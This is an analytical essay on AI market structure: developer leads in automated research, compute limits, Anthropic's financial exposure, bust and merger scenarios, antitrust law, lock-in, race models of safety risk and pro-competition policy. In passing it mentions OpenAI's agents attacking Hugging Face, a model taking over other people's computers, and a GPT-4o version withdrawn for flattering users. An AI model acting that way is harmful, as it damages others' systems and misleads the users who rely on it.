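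Rivals and outsiders may not see a developer's lead while its models are unreleased. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. At twice the old pace, a developer would make as much progress in four months as it previously made in eight. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for research are also getting harder to measure, so even evaluators with access may miss such a lead.

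If every developer holds its models back for the same time, public rankings still reflect the true gaps. They are misleading only when one developer waits longer than the others, which is expensive. For the $1 billion model in Amodei's example, a four-month delay costs as much in lost earnings as the training did, if rivals will make the model obsolete on the same date either way. A developer would accept that loss only if the model were worth more for its own research than on the market. Google could afford to wait longer than Anthropic or OpenAI because it has other businesses.

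### Can computing hold the leader back?

An automated researcher still has to run experiments, which take chips and time. If 40% of the time on a research project goes to waiting for experiments to finish, then even an AI that did all the other work instantly would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that experiments could speed up too, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. This would loosen the limit if researchers didn't use the savings to run larger experiments, but they usually have. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year.

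A shortage of computing would slow everyone's research, but it would not necessarily slow the leader most. The balance depends on who has the chips. If research output grows with the square root of computing, a follower with 50% more research computing than the leader would work 22% faster, enough to cancel a moderate advantage the leader had from better AI researchers. Google could be such a follower because it has its own chips and cloud.

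Commercial success can even slow a leader's research for a few months. When Anthropic ran short of computing in 2026, every chip that served a customer was unavailable for research. Over several years, though, revenue from those customers can help pay for more computing and a larger lead. Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and thinks it will need more.

The need for people may be another limit, partly because developers choose to keep them involved. According to Hunt, Anthropic does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to design successive generations of models without meaningful human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. Supervision slows the feedback loop for a careful leader, but a developer willing to do without it could overtake the others and upset the balance.

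### Do leaders try harder than followers?

The gap equation leaves out how the developers respond to being ahead or behind. In 1993, the economists Christopher Budd, Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled this as a race in which two firms keep spending effort to get ahead of each other. They found that the gap tends to grow if the two firms together earn more when they are further apart, though other effects can outweigh this.

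Suppose that widening the gap by one step would raise the leader's profit by $15 billion and cut the follower's by $3 billion. The leader has more at stake, so it does more research and tends to extend its lead. If the same step would instead raise the leader's profit by only $2 billion and cut the follower's by $5 billion, the follower does more research and tends to catch up.

AI could fit either case. Developers that are close together compete on price, while one that is far ahead can charge a large premium, so their combined profits probably rise at first as the gap widens. But many customers already do most of their work with models well below the frontier. Once a leader serves everyone who will pay for the best model, extending its lead adds little profit. The prospect of a decisive breakthrough would change this, because the last steps toward it would be worth far more than current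 sales. Deterrence between rivals is also weakest at that stage.

A follower may also give up. In a 1983 model of patent races by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm that knows it is slightly behind drops out at once if it can't jump ahead, because the leader can always outpace it. If a single discovery can put the follower ahead, the follower stays in the race and the lead can change hands. AI has so far looked more like the second case, since developers replace their models within months and one strong release has repeatedly moved a company up the rankings.

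Automated research could make such leaps harder. With one good idea, a rival can surpass the leader's model, but it would also have to match the leader's research system, including its agents, records of failed experiments and methods for checking results. But if AI agents become good at finding new ideas, a follower's might find one that the leader's have missed.

### The example of chipmaking

An industry can go from several strong competitors to one leader without self-improving machines, as chipmaking did. As TSMC became the only company at the frontier, some rivals dropped out because they had too few customers to cover the rising costs. GlobalFoundries, for instance, stopped developing its next generation of chips in 2018.

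Intel had the most advanced chip manufacturing for decades, then ran years late with one generation of chips, and TSMC passed it. Intel's long lead didn't protect it from a technical mistake. But TSMC's larger orders gave it more practice at reducing defects, which brought in more customers and paid for the next factory. That feedback was slow compared with what Davidson and Eth imagine, but it was still strong enough for TSMC to leave its rivals behind.

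Knowledge also spread slowly in chipmaking. TSMC, Samsung and Intel can all buy the same advanced machines from ASML, but the machines alone are not enough to match TSMC's results. Much of TSMC's advantage comes from thousands of small adjustments that its engineers learned through practice. Customers never see these adjustments, and rivals can learn little from a finished chip about how to make it cheaply and without defects. AI models are much easier to imitate than TSMC's factories because a rival can train its own model on another model's answers.

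The methods for running automated research may be harder to copy than finished models, because a developer never has to sell the methods. If future progress depends mostly on them, *d* could fall towards the level in chipmaking even while finished models remain easy to imitate. Rivals would keep matching the leader's model from the year before, while the leader moved on to a new one they had not seen.

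## Could a financial bust, mergers or lock-in leave one survivor?

A developer could become the only one left without winning the research race. Its rivals might run out of money, sell themselves to it, or fail to win over its customers even with a better model.

### Fixed bills and free customers

Anthropic orders computing years ahead, but most of its revenue depends on how much customers use its service. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying consumption-based fees. Many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June those contracts guaranteed Anthropic about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, 44 times as much.

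Several totals for these promises are in circulation, because people count different things.

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | The 70% of seven large contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel | Tully |
| At least $475 billion | Future purchases of cloud computing | Kahn |
| $630 billion | All seven contracts, for cloud services and leased equipment | Tully |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing plus leased chips | Kahn |

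Mowshowitz's figure of roughly $800 billion is closest to the last row and is probably a similar total, rounded up. The smallest figure matters most in a bust, because Anthropic would owe that money even if it used none of the computing capacity.

Suppose the $441 billion falls due evenly over seven years, or $63 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, the company's costs other than computing ran at about $23 billion a year, excluding non-cash charges for matching donations. It would then need about $86 billion a year, while its revenue was running at $68 billion. Tully put the company's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion and expected the share sale to add about $100 billion, for a total of about $222 billion.

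| Yearly revenue from now on | Yearly shortfall | Shortfall over seven years | How long $222 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $86 billion (up 26%) | None | None | Indefinitely |
| $68 billion (no change) | $18 billion | $126 billion | 12 years |
| $54 billion (down 20%) | $32 billion | $221 billion | 7 years |
| $41 billion (down 40%) | $45 billion | $316 billion | Just under 5 years |
| $34 billion (down 50%) | $52 billion | $364 billion | Just over 4 years |

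On these assumptions, Anthropic could survive a lasting fall in revenue of about a fifth. If revenue fell by two-fifths, it could never pay everything it owes. Trouble would start well before the cash ran out, because suppliers who foresaw the shortfall would ask for payment in advance and new investors wouldn't want their money to go to old creditors. Without the $100 billion from the share sale, the company would fall slightly short of what it owes even if revenue merely stopped growing.

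The real payments probably start lower and rise as new data centres open, which would give Anthropic more time. It could also cut research or rent out spare computing, though in a bust other developers would be trying to do the same.

### Customers who might all cut back together

A 40% fall in revenue is easier to imagine when a few customers provide most of it. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. If those businesses halved their spending, revenue would fall by 40%, and all the others would have to triple their spending to make up for it. Such an increase looks unlikely, since the median business spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, compared with $10,200 in the top 1%.

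Kharazian adds that most of the heavy spenders are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. If investors lost faith in AI, these customers would run short of money at the same time as the developers.

Ramp's customers may be younger and more technical than American business as a whole, which would exaggerate the concentration. Anthropic also reported in its filing that 11,900 businesses each bring in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. But growth has slowed sharply. In October 2026, spending on tokens by Ramp's businesses rose 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic, while the average price per token fell 21%. At 0.5% a month, revenue would grow by about 6% a year, far below the 26% increase that Anthropic needs in the example. However, one month's figures from one payments company can't establish a trend.

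Investors have become nervous too. The Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Later that month the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes stress in one area more likely to spread, according to Reuters. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. If a developer stopped paying a cloud company that had borrowed to build data centres for it, lenders might become reluctant to finance other developers. But a 12% fall in share prices is far from a bust, and Anthropic's revenue was still rising.

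### Wheeler's railway analogy

Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a railway-style bust could let the dominant AI companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In the crash he has in mind, the failure of Jay Cooke's bank in 1873 bankrupted more than 100 American railways and began a five-year depression, according to Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*.

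The years after 1873 only partly support his warning. Courts appointed receivers who kept most of the bankrupt railways running, and a railway that had stopped paying interest could undercut solvent competitors. The companies tried to end their price wars by sharing out traffic, but most of these agreements broke down. The national network grew from about 53,000 miles in 1870 to 93,000 in 1880.

Large-scale consolidation came after a second crash, in 1893, which put roughly a quarter of the country's track into receivership. Bankers led by J. P. Morgan reorganised the failed companies and combined many of them. The Supreme Court dissolved one of the largest combinations, Northern Securities, in 1904. By 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track. Wheeler is therefore right that a bust can concentrate an industry, but in this case it took two crashes and three decades, and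 it left seven groups rather than one. Many towns, however, depended on a single line.

AI developers might consolidate faster than railways did, because a model can lose most of its value within months. Railway track stays useful for decades, so a bankrupt railway's receiver can wait for a buyer. A bankrupt AI developer would need someone to pay for its next training run while the court dealt with its old debts, and its best researchers could leave in the meantime.

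On the other hand, American bankruptcy law lets a company reject contracts it can't afford. Its suppliers can then claim damages, but they usually recover only part of what they lose. If Anthropic's revenue halved to $34 billion, it couldn't pay for $441 billion of computing, but it might still run a profitable business with less computing, bought at the low prices of a bust. Bankruptcy could therefore wipe out its shareholders but leave a competitor with lower costs, provided the process was quick.

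Much would depend on the creditors. Anthropic owes at least $389.9 billion of its cloud commitments to Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. These companies might accept shares instead of cash, and Google and SpaceXAI would then own more of a direct rival. A government loan could keep the developer independent, as loan guarantees kept Lockheed building airliners for another decade. But Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges governments to prepare to resist demands for such rescues. Refusing would protect taxpayers but make a sale to a larger rival more likely.

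Open-weight models would limit what the survivors could charge. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that these models could be the "stranded assets" of an AI bust, helping new businesses as cheap leftover infrastructure did after earlier busts. Customers could keep running the models after the developers failed, but the models would stop improving unless someone else took over the research.

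### Would regulators let the leaders merge?

The Clayton Act, a US law of 1914, forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Under the 2023 guidelines, regulators presume that a merger does so if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The rise equals twice the product of the two firms' percentage market shares. The companies can try to rebut the presumption.

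| Merger | Index before | Index after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of four equal firms | 2,500 | 3,750 | 1,250 |
| Two of three equal firms | 3,333 | 5,556 | 2,222 |
| OpenAI and Google, at Menlo's shares | 4,067 | 4,625 | 558 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, at Menlo's shares | 4,067 | 7,477 | 3,410 |

All four mergers far exceed the limit. But a merger that matters for technology can fall under it, because the index is based on shares of sales. If Google, with 9% of the market, bought a developer with 5%, the index would rise by only 90 points, even if that developer had one of the best models. Regulators could still object, but they would have to prove harm without the presumption.

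A court would probably block a merger that reduced the number of developers from three to two. Heinz and Beech-Nut, the second- and third-largest American makers of baby food, argued that they had to combine to challenge Gerber, which had 65% of the market. An appeals court blocked the deal in 2001. OpenAI and Google could similarly argue that they had to combine to challenge Anthropic.

The record on mergers that reduce four competitors to three is more mixed. American regulators stopped AT&T from buying T-Mobile in 2011, then let T-Mobile buy the weaker Sprint in 2020 on condition that Dish, a satellite television company, became the new fourth mobile network. Dish never grew into a full replacement for Sprint, and in 2025 its parent company agreed to sell much of the radio spectrum Dish needed. A similar condition for AI would be even harder to satisfy, because a new developer would need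 researchers and computing power as well as a copy of an old model.

After a bust, merging companies could use the failing-firm defence, which allows an otherwise illegal merger if the target would leave the market anyway. They have to show that the target faces a grave probability of failure, that it has little prospect of reorganising in bankruptcy, and that it looked in good faith for a buyer that would harm competition less. American regulators count any offer above the liquidation value, which is the amount the assets would fetch if sold separately. Suppose Google bids $200 billion for a failing developer, Amazon bids $80 billion and the assets would fetch $30 billion. Google's defence fails because Amazon's bid is above the liquidation value and Amazon has no leading model of its own, so a sale to Amazon would leave the number of frontier developers unchanged.

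Merging firms can also make a looser argument, that the target still exists but no longer competes effectively. This argument worked for Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, and a developer that missed a generation of models could make it within a year.

A rival can also get a company's staff and technology without buying the company. Microsoft did this with Inflection in 2024. In July 2025 Google hired the chief executive and some researchers from the coding company Windsurf and paid about $2.4 billion, mostly for a licence to its technology. Hiring staff and taking a non-exclusive licence may not require advance notice to American regulators. Britain's CMA decided that the Inflection deal was a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. By the time a court ruled against such a deal, the researchers would have spent years at their new employer. Baer and Wheeler argue more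 generally in *Too little, too late* that antitrust enforcement after the fact is too slow for technology markets.

Hiring away a rival's researchers works best when the rival is already in trouble. OpenAI stayed at the frontier after losing researchers to Meta because it could pay to keep most of the others. Researchers who leave a failing developer don't all have to join the leader. They can start a new developer, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

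### Does user data favour the largest developer?

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has the features of a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib, who disagree, divide the argument into costs and data. The cost argument rests on the high fixed cost of training. The data argument is that the developer of a popular model collects more questions and reactions from users, and can train on these to improve the model and attract more users. The first developer on the market gets this data before its competitors, so a small early lead could become impossible to overcome.

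Narechania and Sitaraman want the government to act before one company is strong enough to resist. Their proposals include regulating prices and products, financing competitors and building a public alternative.

Goldstein and Salib reply that user data no longer drives progress. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at hard problems with answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics or programming, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Success then depends on how many good problems and simulated environments a developer's engineers can build, which they can do even if the developer has few users. Additional user data is also worth less and less, and can even do harm. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, after training that gave too much weight to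 their approval.

The market's history suggests that having the most user data does not decide who has the best model. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, far more than Claude, yet Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales to businesses.

But Goldstein and Salib go too far when they call user data irrelevant "to a first approximation". In 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers to let it train on their conversations and coding sessions, so it evidently expected that data to be useful. Goldstein and Salib also concede that data from real work could become important again for jobs that are hard to simulate. Their example is a model that learns an electrician's trade by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do. They note that the developer might have to pay that person, in which case the advantage would go to whichever developer could afford to hire the most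 people.

### Assistants that remember their users

A personal AI assistant could keep its users even if their data never improved the underlying model. Over months it learns a person's contacts, habits and unfinished tasks, and gets permission to use their email, calendar and bank card. A user who switched would have to grant those permissions again and wait for the new assistant to learn the rest.

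Suppose this knowledge is worth $10 a month to a user, and a new assistant would take six months to acquire it at a steady pace. Switching then costs the user $30 in lost value. If the user expects a rival's model to stay ahead for a year, that model must be worth $2.50 a month more to justify switching. If the user expects the lead to last three months, it must be worth $10 a month more. Rapid changes of leader, which make business customers switch often, could therefore make consumers stay where they are. If users could transfer their history and the new assistant needed only one month to adapt, switching would cost $5, and a model expected to lead for three months would need to be worth less than $2 a month more.

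*Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. One of the institute's researchers sets out the argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026). Since the middle of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents that act on a user's behalf. Each company wants its agent to replace dozens of separate apps for shopping, travel, news and messages. A dominant agent could charge shops high commissions or favour advertisers, and users who couldn't easily leave would have little protection.

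Colville worries most about companies that already control other products. Google's assistant draws on 29 of its products, including Gmail, Maps and Android, and Microsoft's Copilot draws on 18. France's competition authority reached a similar view in July 2026, finding that building an agent has become fairly easy but winning users has not, partly because Copilot comes with Office, Gemini with Android and Meta AI with WhatsApp. According to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had more than 84% of the world market for agents in May. The authority wants users to be able to change agents "without any significant loss of information or functionality", but its opinion is not legally binding.

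The European Commission has used its binding powers to open large platforms to rival AI assistants. After Meta shut other companies' chatbots out of WhatsApp's business service in January 2026, the Commission ordered it in June to restore their access while an investigation continued. In July it required Google to open 11 Android features to rival assistants, according to *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026). The think tank Bruegel (2026) considers the EU's law on large platforms strong enough to stop the market from tipping to one firm, if regulators use it. Bologa warns that an assistant with access to email and calendars can misuse them, so the Commission can't dismiss every security objection from Google as an excuse.

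Businesses can also become dependent on a developer as they gain experience with its model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a theoretical company that builds a product on one developer's model and gradually learns how to get good results from it. The developer may charge a low price at first so that the company gains enough experience to stay. A rule that forces the developer to share more technical information can backfire, because it makes customers harder to keep, and the developer may respond by raising its price immediately. This problem can disappear if the company's experience also works with other models. Companies that already divide their work among many models, like the large customers on Vercel's gateway, probably gain more of this transferable experience.

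Even strong lock-in wouldn't necessarily favour a single developer. Google controls the defaults on Android, Apple on iPhones, Microsoft in offices and Meta in WhatsApp, so each could keep its own users. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable platform and would have more to lose, although OpenAI already has a very large number of users.

### Which route needs the least?

Of the three routes to one survivor, a financial bust has the fewest requirements, because nobody has to plan or approve it. Revenue would have to fall well below its present level and stay there while investors refused to provide more money. That could bankrupt Anthropic or OpenAI within a few years. But Google and Meta can pay for research with advertising revenue, so a bust alone would probably leave at least two developers.

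Hiring away a rival's staff comes next. It rarely needs advance approval, but it works only if the rival is too weak to keep its researchers, so it would most likely follow a bust. Lock-in would take longer, since one assistant would have to win on phones, in offices and in messaging apps while regulators failed to enforce existing rules. An open merger between two healthy leaders has the most conditions to meet, because American, European and British regulators would all have to accept it.

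Several of these events would probably have to happen in sequence to leave one American survivor, and Google is the best placed to benefit from them. It could outlast a bust, hire the losers' researchers and offer their customers Gemini on Android. Meta would be the hardest rival to remove because it has its own advertising income and users on WhatsApp.

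## Would a lasting balance be better than one developer or many?

No market structure is best in every respect. A single developer would have the most freedom to be cautious, and many developers would charge the lowest prices. A few close rivals may be best at paying for new research, but faster research is an advantage only if the research is reasonably safe.

### Do more developers mean more danger?

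*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

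Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε × *se*/μ. It also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which gives

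*s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.

With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, so each takes fewer precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and *e* is 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

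Adding teams lowers the risk in only one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44% if μ is 2, but lowers it from 3% to about 1% if μ is 5.

In the race model, a lone team has nobody to beat, so it takes every precaution and the risk is zero. That result depends on the assumption that any team can make its AI completely safe if it chooses to. A real monopolist might be careful and still not know how to control its AI system. The race model also has only one race with one winner, whereas AI developers release new systems every few months.

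*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models a period in which AI systems take over AI research. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use for research. A catastrophe at any developer ruins them all, but a faster developer has a better chance of becoming the commercial leader. Each developer considers the danger to its own future but not to its rivals'. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If a common rule set the pace for all of them, the chance would be 6%. A single developer would face the same choice as whoever set that rule.

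These figures describe a scenario, with inputs Gan chose so that three developers would produce the 75% risk in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%. In both versions, the rule matters more than the number of developers. With the 75% figure, going from five developers to three lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, while a rule that binds three developers lowers it by 69. An enforceable version of the slowdown Amodei proposed could therefore provide much of the safety of a monopoly without creating one.

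Rivals may also restrain themselves without a rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. If moving ahead of safety research carries little risk, the firms race. If the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. A catastrophe harms a firm equally whoever causes it, so the potential loss doesn't affect the firm's decision about whether to deploy first. Which result applies to AI probably depends on whether one developer's pause slows the others, because if they would go ahead anyway, the pause gives up the lead without preventing anything.

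The models also differ on secrecy. Armstrong and his co-authors find that teams are safest when they know least about one another, because a team that knows a rival is close behind skimps on safety. But Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. Developers compete again with every new AI model, so Fudenberg and Koh's finding seems more relevant to them.

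In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that in a large enough market, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they can expect to be worse off if they achieve it. They also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

Experimental evidence gives some support to the idea that close competition encourages risk-taking. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of volunteers choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which paid more but added to the player's risk of a setback. Players chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had chosen it, and tended to choose it when they were behind. These findings were exploratory, and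 the data did not support the hypotheses registered beforehand. If developers behave similarly, a balance in which the lead keeps changing would encourage unsafe choices, because some developer is always just behind.

### What rivals add to safety

Competitors have a reason to publicise one another's failures. Amodei, for example, cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents when he called for a slowdown. A monopolist would have no critic with comparable models and expertise, and regulators would have no other developer's models to compare with the monopolist's. Competitors are less useful as critics when they all share the same flaw.

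Having several developers also makes customers less likely to lose all access at once. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of having to withdraw its models. If it is the only developer, that is also the chance that everybody loses access. With three developers whose failures are independent, the chance that all three withdraw in the same year is 1 in 125,000. When Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models in June 2026, its customers could turn to OpenAI or Google.

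By the same arithmetic, having several developers increases the risk if one developer's failure harms everyone. If 2% is instead each developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 2% with one developer to 5.9% with three. A second supplier helps when a model stops working, but not when a model takes over other people's computers. Having several suppliers also protects against outages less than it seems to, because the leading developers rent computing from the same cloud companies.

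### Can a few companies check one another?

Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI can eventually do any mental work a person can, the market for AI models becomes the entire economy, and concentration in that market gives the companies social and political power as well. Having several developers would limit that power. A government that one company threatened could buy from another, and an employee who objected to a company's conduct could work for a competitor. A company that tried to manipulate an election would face rivals with similar technology and good reason to expose the attempt.

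But rivals check one another only where their interests conflict. AI developers compete for customers and researchers, yet all of them would gain from low taxes on AI profits and limited liability for the harm their models cause. Three companies can organise a joint lobbying campaign more easily than a hundred, and American law allows it. The developers don't always agree, however. Anthropic has supported safety rules that fall mainly on large developers like itself, and Meta's chief executive did not want to join a slowdown.

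In February 2026, Amodei predicted that the market would have three or four players. The same month, he told the investor Nikhil Kamath that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which he said had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but that would not change who controls the models.

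A single developer would be easier for a democratic government to supervise, but an undemocratic government would have only one company to take over. With many developers, no company would be powerful enough to dominate the others, but more people could misuse a dangerous model. Korinek and Vipra think publishing models openly, which is very good for competition, might have to stop if the models became dangerous enough.

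### Competition and innovation

In 2005 the economists Philippe Aghion, Nick Bloom, Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and Peter Howitt compared patents and profit margins in British industries from 1973 to 1994. They found that innovation was highest when competition was moderate, so a graph of innovation against competition looked like an upside-down U.

Their explanation is that competition affects evenly matched firms and followers differently. Suppose two firms with equally good products earn $4 billion each, while a firm that is ahead earns $10 billion and its follower earns nothing. Pulling ahead of an equal is then worth $6 billion, and catching up is worth $4 billion. If tougher price competition cuts the profit of equals to $1 billion each, pulling ahead is worth $9 billion but catching up only $1 billion, so equals do more research and followers do less. When competition is low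 to begin with, the increase in research by equals outweighs the decrease by followers. But the extra research also makes one of the equals pull ahead sooner, so at high levels of competition most industries consist of a leader and a discouraged follower. Aamir Hashmi later found a mildly negative relation between competition and innovation in American data, so the pattern is not universal.

Goldstein and Salib use the "sweet spot" to argue against early intervention. They credit the idea to Aghion and Howitt's earlier work on creative destruction, although in that model more market power leads to more research. Goldstein and Salib think the present market may be close to ideal. About four developers can earn high profits from a new model, but followers soon compete those profits away, so the leaders have to innovate again. Even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly, they think the best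 response might be to do nothing for now. They particularly oppose treating AI like a public utility, with one company and regulated prices. Their reason is that even experts disagree about which research will succeed, so many companies need to place large bets, most of which will fail.

This argument is weaker than it looks because a sweet spot can exist without AI being in it. Goldstein and Salib also describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion of revenue but a profit margin of only 1%, because prices barely exceed the cost of running the models. If that 1% also had to pay for research, the four would have $400 billion between them. That is about four times what developers spend now, but it would soon be too little if the cost of a frontier model kept tripling every year. Competition would then be too strong for the companies to fund innovation.

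Goldstein and Salib sympathise with the argument that slower progress would be safer, but set it aside as a separate question. Any judgement about whether a balance is desirable has to address that question. If Gan is roughly right about the danger, the fast research they want to protect is the main drawback of having several developers.

### Prices and public revenue

Governments could tax a monopolist's large profits and share them out. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) estimates how productive AI would have to become before the US government's share of AI income could pay every adult $12,000 a year, or 11% of GDP in total. Market power lowers that threshold by adding profit equal to θ/ε as a share of output, where ε is the elasticity of demand and θ is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index on a scale from 0 to 1.

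With *m* equal firms, θ is 1/*m*, so it falls from 1 under monopoly to 0.5 with two firms, 0.33 with three and 0.1 with ten. Going from one firm to three therefore removes two-thirds of the extra profit, and further entry makes much less difference. A balance among a few developers loses most of the fiscal advantage of a monopoly.

Nayebi's exact thresholds deserve little weight. In his central case, costs take 60% of AI income and the government captures 14.5% of the rest, or 5.8% of the total. Even if AI income made up all of GDP, that would pay for only about half of the transfer. If the government captured a third of the rest, it could collect up to 13.2% of GDP. So how well a government taxes AI profits matters a great deal, however many developers there are.

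Nayebi does not recommend monopoly, and his comparison leaves out consumers' gains, innovation, workers' bargaining power and democratic accountability. To see how much consumers can matter, suppose buyers would gain $400 billion a year if AI were priced at the cost of serving them, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Suppose also that the developers compete as in Cournot's theory, each spends $10 billion a year on training, and the government takes a third of any profit.

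| Developers | Buyers' gain | Profit after training | Government's share of profit | Buyers' gain plus profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $190 billion | $63 billion | $290 billion |
| 3 | $225 billion | $120 billion | $40 billion | $345 billion |
| 5 | $278 billion | $61 billion | $20 billion | $339 billion |
| 10 | $331 billion | −$34 billion | None | $297 billion |

Going from one developer to three costs the government $23 billion but gives buyers another $125 billion. Going from three to five still helps buyers, but the extra training costs more than the lower prices are worth overall. Ten developers would lose money, so that market could not last.

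If nine of the ten developers could copy the other's work for $1 billion each, the total gain would be $378 billion, more than in any row of the table. This is the appeal of the future Gahntz calls Generic AI. But the original developer would earn only $6.6 billion, which would not cover its $10 billion training cost. Many sellers are therefore best for buyers as long as somebody else, such as a government or a company with other reasons to do research, pays for the first model.

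### Policies that could keep several developers in business

A balance among a few developers lasts as long as no leader pulls too far ahead, the group loses no members, and it isn't joined by many new entrants. The main proposals for preserving competition help with the first two conditions but do little for the third or work against it.

| Policy | Stopping a leader from escaping | Keeping a weak developer in business | Keeping followers behind |
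|---|---|---|---|
| Interoperability | Helps | Mixed | Works against it |
| Merger control | Helps if the leader is the buyer | Prevents a takeover but not bankruptcy | Little effect |
| Public computing | Helps if rivals receive it | Helps | Works against it if anyone can use it |
| Government purchasing | Helps if it supports a second supplier | Helps | Little effect |

Interoperability means customers can move easily between developers. Korinek and Vipra suggest common standards for APIs, and services that offer several developers' models for one flat fee. Either would make it harder for a leader to keep customers after losing its technical advantage. A struggling developer could also win customers back quickly, but could lose them just as fast, including to cheap open-weight models.

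Korinek and Vipra also want competition authorities to have stronger powers to stop harmful acquisitions in advance. But blocking a merger doesn't give the weaker company any money, and if it then goes bankrupt, the market loses a developer anyway.

Publicly funded computing lowers the cost of staying at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib doubt it would achieve much, since private investors already spend so heavily that public money might only replace theirs. They make an exception for a state project with a goal companies would not pursue. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can improve matters in some circumstances, but that giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner. A government that provides computing without safety conditions could preserve the balance but make the race more dangerous.

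Government purchasing can be a cheap way to keep a second supplier. If a government spends $10 billion a year on AI and gives 30% of the work to a developer that charges 10% more, it pays an extra $300 million a year. Nayebi suggests that public agencies require large AI vendors to disclose where their computing comes from. This would also show whether two apparently separate suppliers would fail together.

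A fifth proposal, compulsory sharing of research, targets a leader that uses its AI to speed up its own research. Korinek and Vipra suggest requiring developers to disclose their results and give outsiders prompt access to their best tools. Gan finds that if every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. In practice, developers would publish late or hold something back, and foreign rivals would read whatever appeared. Sharing could therefore prevent a collapse to one developer by dissolving the oligopoly into many.

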